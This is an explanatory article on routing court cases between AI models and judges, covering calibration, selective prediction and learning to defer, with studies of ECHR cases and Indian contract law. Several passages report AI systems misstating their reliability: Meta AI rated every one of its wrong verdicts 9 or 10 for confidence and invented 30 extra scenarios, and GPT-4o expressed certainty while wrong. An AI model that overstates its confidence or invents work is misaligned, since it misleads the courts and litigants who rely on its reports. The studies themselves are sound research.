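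Risk control directly limits the error rate among the cases the machine decides. The court tries different thresholds on past cases, computes an upper confidence limit on the machine's error rate at each one, and chooses the threshold that lets the machine decide the most cases while keeping that limit below a ceiling. A strict ceiling can leave the machine few cases to decide. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), language models checked other models' answers to factual questions. On one difficult set of questions, the best checker could rule on only 53% of a strong model's answers, even with a permitted error rate of 20%.

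### Eighty ways to be unsure about human rights

Santosh and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of selective prediction in law. They used about 11,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints that a state has violated the European Convention on Human Rights. They trained the models on 9,000 cases from 2001 to 2016 and tested them on 1,000 cases from 2017 to 2019.

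The models had three tasks, covering 14 articles of the Convention. In the first, they predicted from the facts of a case which articles the applicant had invoked. In the second, they predicted from the facts alone which articles the court found the state had violated. In the third, they predicted violations again but were also given the articles the applicant had invoked, which a real court would know. For each task, Santosh and colleagues tested 80 configurations, combining five language models, four confidence functions and four training methods. The models were from the BERT family and are small by current standards.

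Dropout gave better confidence estimates than softmax on all three tasks. One measure of this is how often a wrong prediction has higher confidence than a right one, across all pairs of wrong and right predictions. The rate would be 0% for a perfect confidence function and 50% for a random one. The table gives the rates for two versions of LexLM, a legal language model, on the hardest task, predicting violations from the facts alone. Disagreement between dropout runs can be measured in different ways, and the table uses the one that did best overall.

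| Model | Wrong order, softmax | Wrong order, dropout |
|---|---|---|
| LexLM, base size | 13.1% | 8.8% |
| LexLM, large | 18.6% | 7.8% |

Santosh and colleagues conclude that larger models are more accurate but also more overconfident on the harder tasks. The table shows that this depends on how one measures confidence. The large model ranked its predictions worse than the small one did with softmax, but slightly better with dropout. So a court that upgraded its model and kept using softmax to measure confidence could get more accurate predictions but worse routing.

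A model pretrained on Indian and American law, but not on the European court's judgments, ranked its predictions by confidence better than the other models of its size, although models pretrained on those judgments were more accurate. Santosh and colleagues suspect that the more accurate models had learned accidental regularities in how the court writes. Adding a penalty for confident mistakes during training improved the ranking on average, while training the models directly for calibration made it worse.

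The rarely violated articles are this study's closest equivalent to unusual cases. For five of the 14 articles, the court had found violations in fewer than 1% of the training cases. Dropout still beat softmax on these articles, but the large LexLM model performed poorly, and the penalty for confident mistakes helped less because the models had so few violations to learn from. Overconfidence was generally greater for the frequently violated articles, but a model can be right about a rare article nearly every time by predicting "no violation". A good score on a rare article is therefore little evidence that the model would be uncertain about the one application in several hundred that succeeds.

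All these results come from models that classified decided cases using the statements of fact in finished judgments. The court often settles the wording of those statements only once it knows the outcome, so the text may contain hints of the decision. A router would have to work from the parties' filings instead. Santosh and colleagues say they do not advocate using such systems in courts.

### A router that decides 14% of cases

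Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, took the 1,000 test cases from the same collection and built something closer to a working router. Saka has a commercial interest in the results, as an employee of JudicialMind, which sells AI agents to law firms and corporate legal departments, but reports several of the work's failures frankly.

The task was simpler than in the earlier study because the models only had to predict whether the court found at least one violation. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 read the facts of 200 cases, half of which had a violation, and scored each paragraph as well as the whole case. For comparison, Saka trained a simple statistical model on word frequencies.

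The language models did no better than the word counts. In random pairs of one case with a violation and one without, GPT-5.5 gave the case with the violation the higher score 85% of the time, Opus 83% and the word counts 84%, with overlapping margins of error. One possible reason is that the court's wording of the facts contains hints about the outcome, which a word counter can exploit as well as a language model can.

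Saka also tested a popular proposal to combine the paragraph scores with more elaborate mathematics, but this mostly made the results worse. In one case, an elderly man had tried to establish paternity of his child, and the national courts rejected his claim as out of time without considering his reasons or the child's interests. Opus put the probability of a violation at 70%, and the court found one. A formula that treated each paragraph as independent evidence combined the nine paragraph scores into a probability of 12%. The formula started from a base rate of 89.8%, the share of training cases that had violations, so it counted a paragraph that Opus had scored at 0.70 as evidence against a violation. Averaging the nine scores gave 79%.

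Saka reports that combining the scores nevertheless made the language models safer, because the system caught about 87% of its would-be errors instead of 68%. It did so partly by escalating far more cases. With Opus alone, the system decided 51% of the sample and got about 14% of those cases wrong, while with the combination it decided 21% and got about 22% wrong. The share of errors caught can rise even as the decisions get worse, because a system that makes more mistakes when forced to answer has more to catch.

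The main result comes from a tuned version of the router, which recalibrates the scores, sets separate thresholds for each outcome and applies risk control. Saka tested it on all 1,000 cases. The language models had scored only 200 of them, so this test can only have used the word-count model. The table shows the results with a target of 95% accuracy, along with the expected results of a crude alternative that chooses 14% of the cases at random, predicts a violation in all of them and sends the rest to judges.

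| Router | Cases decided | Right among those decided | Would-be errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned conformal prediction | 29% | 85.9% | 72.1% |
| Tuned router | 14% | 96.8% | 96.3% |
| Random choice, always "violation" | 14% | 89.8% | 86% |

The court found a violation in 89.8% of the test cases, so always predicting a violation would be right that often. The untuned router was less accurate than that on the cases it kept, although its conformal guarantee held. The tuned router did better, at 96.8%. Catching 96.3% of errors is also an improvement, but escalating 86% of cases at random would catch about 86% of them.

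With the costs in the Chow example, the tuned router is only slightly cheaper than sending every case to a judge. Out of 1,000 cases, it sends 860 to judges and decides about five wrongly, for a total cost of 860 + 5 × 20 = 960. Sending every case to a judge would cost 1,000, and using the untuned router would cost about 1,470. In the deposit court, a router with the tuned router's referral rate would send 86,000 claims a year to judges who have time for 5,000.

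The tuned router also failed to control its errors on the rarer outcome. Saka split the 1,000 cases in half at random 200 times, choosing the thresholds on one half and checking them on the other. For violations, the error rate exceeded the permitted level in 1.5% of the splits. For cases without a violation, it exceeded that level in 46%, and Saka acknowledges that the guarantee does not hold for these cases.

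The cause is a shortage of examples. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 5%, a court needs at least 59 decided cases without a mistake, because 0.95 to the power of 59 is just under 5%. Half of the test set contains about 51 cases without a violation (Saka puts the number nearer 75, but 10.2% of 500 is 51). Cases that ought to change the law are much rarer. If the deposit court receives ten a year, it would need about six years to collect 59, and someone would have to recognise each one.

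*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), which considers abstention in criminal sentencing, warns that models may abstain more often for women and people from racialised communities because the training data under-represent them. These defendants would then more often face a judge who has no input from the model, which could help or hurt them depending on the judge.

### Agreement with past outcomes

Saka's router counts a decision as right if it matches the court's. A guarantee based on that standard describes how often the router will agree with past judges on cases similar to the calibration set. Randomly splitting a single collection makes the calibration and test cases similar by design, but a real court would calibrate on old cases and decide new ones, which may differ.

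Within those limits, selective prediction suits disputes like the stained carpet, where judges have split and the model's uncertainty reflects that split. It is much less useful for the phone lock, where a few early rulings that happen to agree can make the model confident. *Cherry-pick Override* describes a similar failure outside law. Language models assessing factual claims often confidently chose one side when the evidence both supported and contradicted the claim. A confidence threshold cannot catch these errors because the model is confident when it makes them.

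Even a stricter threshold would hardly help with the wife's claim. Raising it from 95% to 99% would send thousands of carpet disputes to judges before it sent her claim. In a test on past cases, sending her claim to a judge would even count as a loss, because it lowers coverage without removing an error.

Records from the European court offer a rough check on whether disagreement goes with legal importance. In *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2024) collected the judges' votes on 17,604 alleged violations, about 7% of which were split. Their model did worse on the split votes, scoring 54 out of 100, compared with 69 on the unanimous ones. But among the split votes, how hard a case was for the model had almost no relation to how deeply the judges disagreed. The correlation was −0.07, which could easily be chance.

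Each year the court also selects "key cases", which often raise complex and new legal issues. Xu and colleagues expected more disagreement in these cases than in others, but found slightly less. Experts suggested that the court picks key cases after the judgment and prefers those on which the judges agreed, to keep its case law coherent. If so, the "key case" label partly reflects consensus, and the finding is weak evidence about how contested the issues looked when the cases arrived. Even so, the finding doesn't support the idea that a router could find legally important cases by looking for likely disagreement.

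The court sends cases that fall under well-established case law to a committee of three judges. Others may go to a chamber of seven, and a Grand Chamber of 17 hears some cases on request. This sorting doesn't depend on predicting the outcome, so an application that is very likely to succeed can still go to a larger bench because there is little case law on its question.

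## Confidence that language models state on legal questions

Most of the European court experiments used models trained to predict that court's decisions. A court building a router today would more likely start with a general language model, which can read the file, look up the law and draft a judgment. Saka asked two such models to score the likelihood of a violation, but there are other ways to measure a language model's confidence.

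### Getting a number out of a model

The simplest way to get a language model's confidence is to prompt it for both an answer and the probability that the answer is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) did this with 11 models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* and found that the models, like people, tend to give round numbers. On one set of questions, 61% of the probabilities from reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with 91% from simpler chat models. Rounding gives many cases the same score, so a router can't rank them against each other.

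Models also express confidence in words. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4o answer general exam questions using phrases such as "I think" or "I'm certain". When it expressed strong certainty, it was wrong 11% of the time in English and 18% in Mandarin. It hedged in 59% of its Japanese answers but expressed strong certainty in 80% of its Mandarin ones. A router that relied on such phrases would therefore send more cases to judges in some languages than in others, regardless of their content.

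A second method calculates confidence from the probability that a language model computes for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Suppose the model must answer T for tenant or L for landlord, and gives T a probability of 0.60 and L 0.15, with the rest spread over other tokens. Its confidence in T is then 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.15), or 80%.

Measuring confidence by the probability of the answer token works badly when the model reasons before it answers. Once the model has written "so the tenant should win", it is almost certain to answer "T" for tenant, however weak the reasoning was. Michael and colleagues compared token probabilities with the confidence that models state in numbers, using GPT-4o and two Llama models. The stated numbers were usually slightly better calibrated. They could not get usable token probabilities for OpenAI's o3 or the DeepSeek models.

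The third method is to ask the same question repeatedly. Models choose tokens partly at random, so the answers can differ. If eight out of ten favour the tenant, the confidence is 80%. Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, tried something similar in *United States v. Deleon* (2024). *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help* (Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman) describes how he collected many answers from several models and looked for a "common core".

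The court can also reword the question without changing its legal content, for instance by describing the landlord's side first. If the answer changes, it depended on something that should not matter.

### Measuring calibration

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far a model's confidence is from its accuracy. It groups answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

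ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 old deposit claims and reports only two levels of confidence.

| Stated confidence | Claims | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 51 | 85% | 10 points |
| 70% | 40 | 32 | 80% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 points, or 0.10. The model's average confidence is 85% and its overall accuracy is 83%, so it looks well calibrated if only the averages are compared. But a court that let the model decide the claims with 95% stated confidence would expect 5% of those decisions to be wrong, and 15% would be.

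Michael and colleagues included 86 logic puzzles from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. A typical puzzle involves finding a schedule that satisfies a list of conditions. The puzzles require no knowledge of law, but they test whether a model can apply several rules at once.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 0.01 |
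| OpenAI o3 | 97% | 82% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 89% | 0.57 |

GPT-4o was more confident than o3 but solved far fewer puzzles, so a court can't keep the same confidence threshold when it changes models. These models date from 2024 and 2025. The best ones solved nearly all the puzzles, and newer models probably would too.

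The study also found, more generally, that confidence changes less than accuracy as questions get harder. To test this, Michael and colleagues asked the models to guess the age at which a person would die and to estimate the probability that the guess was within a given number of years of the actual age. The models' stated confidence averaged 34% for a margin of one year, where the true probability was about 10%, and 81% for a margin of 20 years, where it was 92%. If the same happens in law, a threshold tuned on ordinary deposit claims will be too lenient on the difficult ones.

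### Wrong at nine out of ten

In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested how confident AI systems say they are in their answers to legal questions. They wrote 60 short scenarios about Indian contract law, most based on decided cases, and removed names and other identifying details. In early 2026 they gave the scenarios to ChatGPT (running GPT-5.2), Perplexity's search-based system and Meta AI on WhatsApp. They asked each system to act as a senior jurist and give a definitive verdict, the supporting statute and a confidence score from 1 to 10.

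| System | Right | Wrong | Wrong at confidence 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 53 | 7 | 4 (6.7% of all cases) |
| Perplexity | 46 | 14 | 9 (15.0%) |
| Meta AI | 41 | 19 | 19 (31.7%) |

Meta AI gave a confidence score of 9 or 10 every time it made an error. A router that escalated every case with a score below 9 would have caught three of ChatGPT's seven errors, five of Perplexity's 14 and none of Meta AI's. After the last scenario, Meta AI made up 30 more and decided those with high confidence too.

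Ten of the scenarios concerned a 2018 amendment that made it easier to force a party to perform a contract. The systems did worst on these, and John and colleagues suspect that the many older judgments in the training data outweighed the new statute. The evidence for this is weak, since each system got only one more case right on damages, a category that tested older law.

One of the ten is especially relevant to routing because the law was unsettled. India's Supreme Court held in 2022 that the amendment did not apply to earlier contracts, but withdrew that judgment in 2024. Meta AI treated the question as settled and gave a confidence of 10. Requiring a definitive verdict probably encouraged this, as John and colleagues acknowledge, but the system could still have reported a lower score.

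### Answers that change and answers that don't

Newsom had first consulted chatbots in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* (2024), a case about whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Google had replaced one of the chatbots, Bard, with Gemini three months before the opinion came out. Nielsen and colleagues repeated the queries about a year later and found that the answer had changed with the model.

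Other studies found that a single model's answers can be unstable. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) summarises work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win in hypothetical disputes. Some models gave inconsistent answers to as many as half of the questions, even with the randomness setting at zero. Waldon and colleagues found that slight changes in wording often produced markedly different answers.

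A router could detect instability of this kind, but a model can also answer consistently when a question has no agreed answer. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five models were asked whether to break a contract when a better deal came along and the other side could be fully compensated. In the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Repeating the question to either model would suggest near certainty. Asking both would reveal the disagreement, so a court that uses agreement as its signal should sample several models. Even then, Nielsen and colleagues warn against assuming that a consistent answer is correct.

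### Three reasons for doubt

Suppose a model reports 60% confidence on each of three deposit claims. In the first, the landlord relies on a recent regulation that the model has not seen. The second is the phone-lock claim, which no statute or precedent settles. In the third, the lease requires the tenant to leave the flat "reasonably clean", and lawyers who agree on that rule disagree about whether dusty shelves break it.

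The machine may be able to decide the first claim if it is given a copy of the regulation. The phone-lock claim needs a court that can make law. A judge could also settle the claim about the dusty shelves, but the decision would add little to the law. The router can't distinguish these claims using only the stated confidence, so it must escalate all three or none.

The court can identify the first kind, a gap in the model's knowledge, by giving the model the relevant legal texts, asking again, and checking whether its confidence jumps. Separating the other two is harder because the model's explanation of why it is unsure may not be the real cause. Posner similarly noted, in a lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, that the reasons a model gives for a decision may not be what produced it.

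Another option is to let the model answer "unsettled". *Cherry-pick Override* tested a similar label in fact-checking experiments, though not on legal questions. Four recent models could mark a claim as supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence. The prompt included a detailed description of the "conflicting" label, three examples and an instruction not to pick a side in such cases. On 150 claims labelled as conflicting in the dataset, the models still picked a side between 21% and 48% of the time.

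The results were more encouraging in a follow-up test, which asked the models in a fresh conversation only whether the evidence pointed both ways. Two models gave results reliable enough to use. They identified the conflict in about two thirds of the claims where they had wrongly picked a side, and reported one in fewer than 12% of the claims where picking a side had been correct. This suggests that a court could ask a model whether the law is settled as a separate question from who should win. Detecting unsettled law may be harder than detecting conflicting evidence, though, because the model has to infer a gap in the law from what is missing in the text.

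### Judges and models on the same case

Posner and Saran repeated an experiment that Daniel Klerman and Holger Spamann had run with 61 US federal judges. In the case, a driver had injured a passenger, and a court valued the passenger's pain and suffering at $750,000. Kansas law limits such damages to $250,000, while Nebraska law has no limit, and the judge had to decide which state's law applied.

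The experiment had eight versions, which varied whether the judge sat in Wyoming or South Dakota, which state the accident happened in, and whether the driver or the passenger was more sympathetic. Wyoming has a firm rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened, while South Dakota has a looser standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to mean the state where the driver and passenger both lived.

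GPT-5 read the same briefs and legal sources as the judges and decided each version 25 times. It followed the law, as the experimenters defined it, in all 200 runs. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, while the judges followed the law in 52% of their decisions.

GPT-5's consistency in these results did not indicate where judges would disagree. Every judge followed the law in two versions, and only 54% did in another, but GPT-5 gave the same answer every time in all three. This comparison is rough because only about eight judges saw each version, but the European court's split votes support the same conclusion.

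GPT-5 also gave the same answer in all 100 South Dakota runs, although Posner and Saran are not certain that the standard requires the answer the experimenters counted as correct. Some of the judges' "errors" may therefore have been legitimate uses of discretion. Posner said in the lecture that close calls should stay with people: "I want a human to flip the coin". A router that measured GPT-5's consistency would have found no close calls in this experiment.

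The judges applied the Kansas limit on compensation in only 31% of their cases, although the law required it in 46%. They may have thought it unjust to limit what a badly injured person could receive. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck down similar limits. If that is why the judges avoided the limit, their mistakes contained information about which rule people in their position would like to change. GPT-4o avoided the limit in a similar way, but GPT-5, the more accurate model, did not, so its answers lacked this information.

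### Asking which precedents to revisit

An appeal judge is often free to depart from a precedent. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) used an experiment by Spamann and Klöhn to test whether GPT-4o would do so. The model acted as an appeal judge at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and had to uphold or reverse a military commander's conviction. Half the runs included a persuasive but non-binding precedent for upholding the conviction, and the other half included one for reversing it. The commander was either remorseful or openly contemptuous of the tribunal.

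GPT-4o upheld the remorseful defendant's conviction in all 25 runs when the precedent favoured doing so. Law students upheld it about 91% of the time, and federal judges about 40%. The full study had only 31 judges, and GPT-4o worked from summaries because the trial judgment was too long for it. Still, the model rarely departed from this precedent, although it was free to, and prompting it to behave more like a human judge did not change that.

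Training on more judgments might not help either. Sympathy affected the judges' decisions, but their written reasons never mentioned it. A model trained on published opinions may therefore miss what made a judge resist a precedent.

These results show how models decide when asked to apply the law. Asking them to criticise it is a different task, and Katz and Zamir (2026) found in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* that the instruction makes a large difference. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lawyers, judges and laypeople in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. Humans balanced legal rules against fairness, whereas the models largely ignored fairness when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to do justice.

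A router could use this by having the model decide each file twice, once told to follow the law and once told to aim for justice, and sending the file to a judge if the results differ. Given the 1950s precedent, the wife would lose her deposit claim under the first instruction and would probably win it under the second. The claim would then go to a judge even though the legal prediction was almost certain.

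The drawback would be many other escalations. A landlord whose bank delays a payment until day 31 owes double, and a model told to do justice might excuse him, but that doesn't mean the deadline should change. The choice of model would also affect which rules come under review, since models can differ as sharply as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 did about breaking contracts. What a model labels unjust also depends on its training, and one trained only on texts from the 1950s might not have applied that label to giving the husband his wife's deposit.

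## Deciding whether a human would do better

A judge won't always do better than the model on cases the model is unsure about. The model may be only 52% sure who should pay for a stained carpet, but a judge looking at the same blurry photographs may be guessing too. A router that uses only the model's confidence would send the judge this case anyway. Learning to defer instead estimates how likely the model and the judge each are to be right about a case, and sends it to the judge if the judge has the better chance.

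### Adding the judge to the calculation

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named the method in *Predict Responsibly* and used a judge as an example. If a model's predictions are uncertain for some group of defendants, but the judge is even less accurate about them or is biased against them, it may be better to let the model decide.

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every case sent to a human. Learning to defer replaces that fixed penalty with the human's expected error on each case. Madras and colleagues proved that the two methods are equivalent if the human is equally reliable on every case.

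Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible rule when every error counts the same:

defer if P(judge is right | file) ≥ P(machine is right | file)

If reviews also have a cost, the judge's advantage must be large enough to cover it. Suppose again that a review costs 1 and an error costs 20. The judge must then be at least five percentage points more likely than the machine to be right. Chow's rule sent the stained carpet claim to a judge because the machine's 52% chance of being right was below the required 95%. If judges get such claims right 54% of the time, their advantage is only two points, so the new rule lets the machine decide.

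A judge can do better than even an excellent model by learning things that aren't in the file, for instance by questioning a tenant. To route cases well, the router needs only to identify from past results which kinds of case go better when a judge hears them, without predicting what the judge will learn.

Madras and colleagues tested the method on records of American defendants, predicting who would reoffend. Real judges' decisions were hard to obtain, so they used a second model to simulate the judge and gave it one extra fact about each defendant. In one test, they reversed the simulated judge's predictions about younger defendants 30% of the time. The router learned to send the judge fewer younger defendants and more older ones, and the best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the simulated judge alone. Real judges' weaknesses may not follow such a simple pattern.

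### What the training data must contain

Each training example contains the case file, the right outcome and the decision a human made. Mozannar and Sontag's method adds a third possible answer, "judge", to the model's "tenant" and "landlord". Training raises the score of the right outcome in every past case, and also raises the score of "judge" whenever the human got the case right.

Suppose the tenant has a 70% chance of being in the right, the landlord has 30%, and a judge would get the case right 80% of the time. A perfectly trained model divides each number by their sum, 1.8, which gives scores of 39% for "tenant", 17% for "landlord" and 44% for "judge". The case goes to a judge because "judge" has the highest score.

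The model can also specialise in the cases it will keep. *Differentiable Learning Under Triage* (Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2021) showed that a model trained to decide every case is often not the best one for deciding only some of them. But if the humans are unavailable, a specialised model has to decide the cases it is worst at. For this reason, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) train the model and the router separately in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*.

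### When judges have time for one case in ten

Suppose the deposit court receives 1,000 claims in a month and its judges can hear 100. The table shows how many errors the machine and the judges would each make if they decided every claim of a given type.

| Type of claim | Claims | Machine's errors | Judges' errors | Errors avoided by using judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stain with blurry photographs | 100 | 45 | 42 | 3 |
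| Spoken agreement about repairs | 100 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Calculation of interest | 200 | 4 | 12 | −8 |
| Late return of the deposit | 600 | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If the machine decides everything, it makes 85 errors. Sending judges the claims it is least certain about, which are the ones about stains, leaves 82 errors. Sending them the claims about spoken agreements instead leaves 65, because judges can question both sides about what they said. Okati and colleagues proved that when humans can take only a limited number of cases, the best approach is to rank the cases by the machine's expected error minus the human's, and send them from the top until the humans run out of time or would no longer do better than the machine. For a new claim, the court has to estimate both errors from the file.

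Judges also differ in accuracy. Suppose judge A would decide the first of two claims correctly 90% of the time and the second 85% of the time, while judge B's rates are 88% and 60%. Each has time for one claim. Giving the first claim to A, who is slightly better at it, leaves the second to B, for an average accuracy of 75%. Swapping the claims raises the average to 86.5%. Alves and colleagues solve this assignment problem for a whole team, with a separate workload limit for each person.

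The method needs only one person's decision per training case, which suits courts, where usually one trial judge decides each case. In tests with nine simulated fraud analysts, it cut the cost of errors by an average of 8.4% compared with other methods. A court might still reject it, because many courts assign judges at random so that nobody can choose who hears a case, and matching claims to judges by predicted accuracy would end random assignment.

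A fixed monthly cap also ignores the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) includes the delay each referral causes for later cases in the cost of a review. If an error still costs 20 and a backlog raises the total cost of a referral from 1 to 4, the confidence the machine needs to keep a claim falls from 95% to 80%. When the queue is full, the machine decides every new claim, however doubtful. This makes good use of the judges' time, but one of two identical claims can go to a judge and the other to the machine because they arrived in different weeks. The method also assumes that the experts are always right.

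### Right according to whom

To measure a judge's accuracy, the deferral rule needs a right answer that doesn't come from that judge. Court records often contain only one judgment per case. If that judgment serves as both the right answer and the judge's decision, judges are perfectly accurate by definition, and the rule sends them every case. Adding a penalty for each review only reduces the rule to Chow's rule, because judges still count as equally reliable on every case.

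The court could ask a second judge to decide a sample of old cases and treat the original judgments as the right answers. Human accuracy is then the rate at which judges agree. If every judge and the machine would apply the 1950s precedent to the wife's claim, the judges and the machine both score 100%, and sending her claim to a judge gains nothing.

The result is worse if some judges resist the precedent. Suppose 90% would apply it and 10% would find a way around it. A machine that always applies it matches a randomly chosen judge 90% of the time, while another randomly chosen judge does so only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If a quarter of judges resist, the machine matches 75% of the time and the second judge 62.5%. The machine's lead grows from 8 points to 12.5, so by the router's measure, the case for keeping the wife's claim away from judges gets stronger as they start to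 turn against the precedent.

Training the router on the legally correct answer instead of a judge's decision doesn't solve this problem. GPT-5 followed the law more reliably than federal judges in the experiment on Kansas and Nebraska damages, so the router would leave all such cases with the machine, including those in which judges may have been resisting the limit on compensation. This approach also assumes that judges follow the law and don't make it. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o failed to imitate judges in their earlier experiment partly because it relied on the same "official story".

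Better labels can at least keep the system from copying past mistakes. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues re-examined 188 Los Angeles debt cases in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). In each case, the court had granted a default judgment, which a creditor can get when the debtor doesn't respond. A model trained on those decisions would have learned that all 188 creditors were entitled to judgment. At least three law students checked every case against seven legal requirements, and the majority view became the new label. The new labels showed that 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller award, and 32% needed corrected paperwork first.

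The new labels still reflect the requirements as the court applied them in September 2025. Several of its judges are considering a stricter reading of the rules on hearsay, which limit the use of statements made outside court as evidence. If a judge adopted this reading, the resulting decisions could count as errors under these labels.

### What judges do with an escalated case

These calculations usually assume that a human will decide an escalated case as if no machine were involved. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, with 259 clinicians choosing treatments for patients with acute breathing problems. The clinicians made the right decision 62% of the time on their own, but 50% of the time when they saw a wrong AI prediction.

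Other clinicians saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong prediction. This restored part of the lost accuracy, but they still left patients who needed treatment untreated more often than clinicians working without AI did. Before starting, they had all confirmed that the message did not indicate whether the patient was ill. If judges react similarly, a tenant could do worse before a judge who knows that the machine deferred on the claim than before one who doesn't. The study included no judges, and the effect could go in a different direction in court.

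*Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) also found that people's accuracy in a wildlife conservation task changed significantly depending on whether they saw the AI's prediction and whether they knew the AI had deferred to them.

Hiding the prediction might help less in court than the clinical study suggests. Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, so only about 11% of those were right. A real router has no access to the correct answers. The figures Saka reports for the tuned human rights router imply that about 85% of its predictions on escalated cases were right. Hiding all of them would protect judges from some errors but also deprive them of many correct predictions.

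*Unequal Uncertainty* considers an alternative, selective friction, in which the human sees the prediction along with a warning that it is uncertain. The human can still use the prediction, but may follow it despite the warning. *Man and machine* (2026) reviews experiments in which judges and jurors tended to anchor, or stay close to a number they had already seen. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court required written warnings on reports from COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. *Unequal Uncertainty* doubts that such warnings make judges sceptical, since judges can do little to evaluate the tool and the score may already have anchored them.

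Overriding an algorithm doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. *Unequal Uncertainty* cites work by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, who found that most human overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged. A small group of decision-makers did beat the algorithm, but nobody has found a reliable way to identify such people in advance.

The wording of a draft also affects how much people trust it. Rathi and colleagues note that people rely more on plain answers than on answers that express strong certainty. A draft judgment in ordinary legal prose is a plain answer, so a judge might trust it more than one containing explicit statements of confidence. In their own experiment, bilingual people answering trivia questions were more likely to ignore expressions of doubt in Japanese than in English.

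The most encouraging evidence comes from Los Angeles. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant that checks each legal requirement and links its recommendation to highlighted passages in the file. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those who used it were on average 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster per requirement than those who didn't. The gains were largest when the work involved searching long documents. The students could check each recommendation against the file, because the question was whether a document contained something. A draft that applies the 1950s precedent to the wife's claim would pass the same kind of check, because the draft describes the precedent accurately.

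### Who gets a human judge

A confidence threshold can affect groups differently even if it is the same for everyone. Suppose the deposit court's model has learned that tenants with lawyers usually win. Among 100 tenants with good claims but no lawyer, it correctly predicts a win for 50 at 80% confidence and for 20 at 95%. It wrongly predicts a loss for the other 30, also at 95%. If the machine decides all 100 claims, it gets 70% right. With a threshold of 90%, it decides only the 50 claims it predicted at 95% confidence, and gets 40% of them right.

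Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found this pattern in a set of celebrity photographs, one of the five collections of images and text they tested. On the others, abstention usually helped the worst-off group less than the rest, or had mixed effects. For example, when a model that compared pairs of sentences answered only the half it was most confident about, its accuracy on the worst-off group rose from 65% to 75%, while its accuracy on the next-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. None of the collections was legal, but in each the model had learned a misleading shortcut, like the one about lawyers.

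Jones and colleagues largely fixed the problem by training models to be about equally accurate for every group before they abstain on any cases. Raising the threshold then helped all the groups. This training requires knowing which group each past case belongs to, and a court may not have recorded that or may not have thought of the group that matters.

Groups can also differ in how often their cases go to a human. *Unequal Uncertainty* argues that this could be unlawful in the United Kingdom. Under the Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule is indirect discrimination if it puts people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. An uncertainty threshold could meet this definition if it made a model abstain more often in women's cases. To defend the threshold, a court would have to explain why it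 didn't recalibrate the model or set different thresholds for different groups.

It is less clear whether escalation is a disadvantage. In the systems that *Unequal Uncertainty* examines, a human decides every case, and abstention only removes the machine's advice. People whose cases go without that advice may wait longer and depend more on which official they get. In a two-track court, abstention is the only way to reach a judge without an appeal, so the group with fewer escalations could be the disadvantaged one. Its members may get faster and more consistent decisions, but fewer of them have their case heard by a judge.

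Human review also helps less when reviewers have little time for each case. Staff attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend an average of four minutes on each default judgment request and must check more than a dozen requirements in that time. The law students who relabelled the cases took about 14 minutes per case. If a router doubles the number of escalations without adding judges, each escalated case gets half as much of a judge's time. Four minutes may be enough to spot a missing document, but the wife would need much longer to persuade a judge that the 1950s precedent is wrong.

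## Detecting cases unlike the training data

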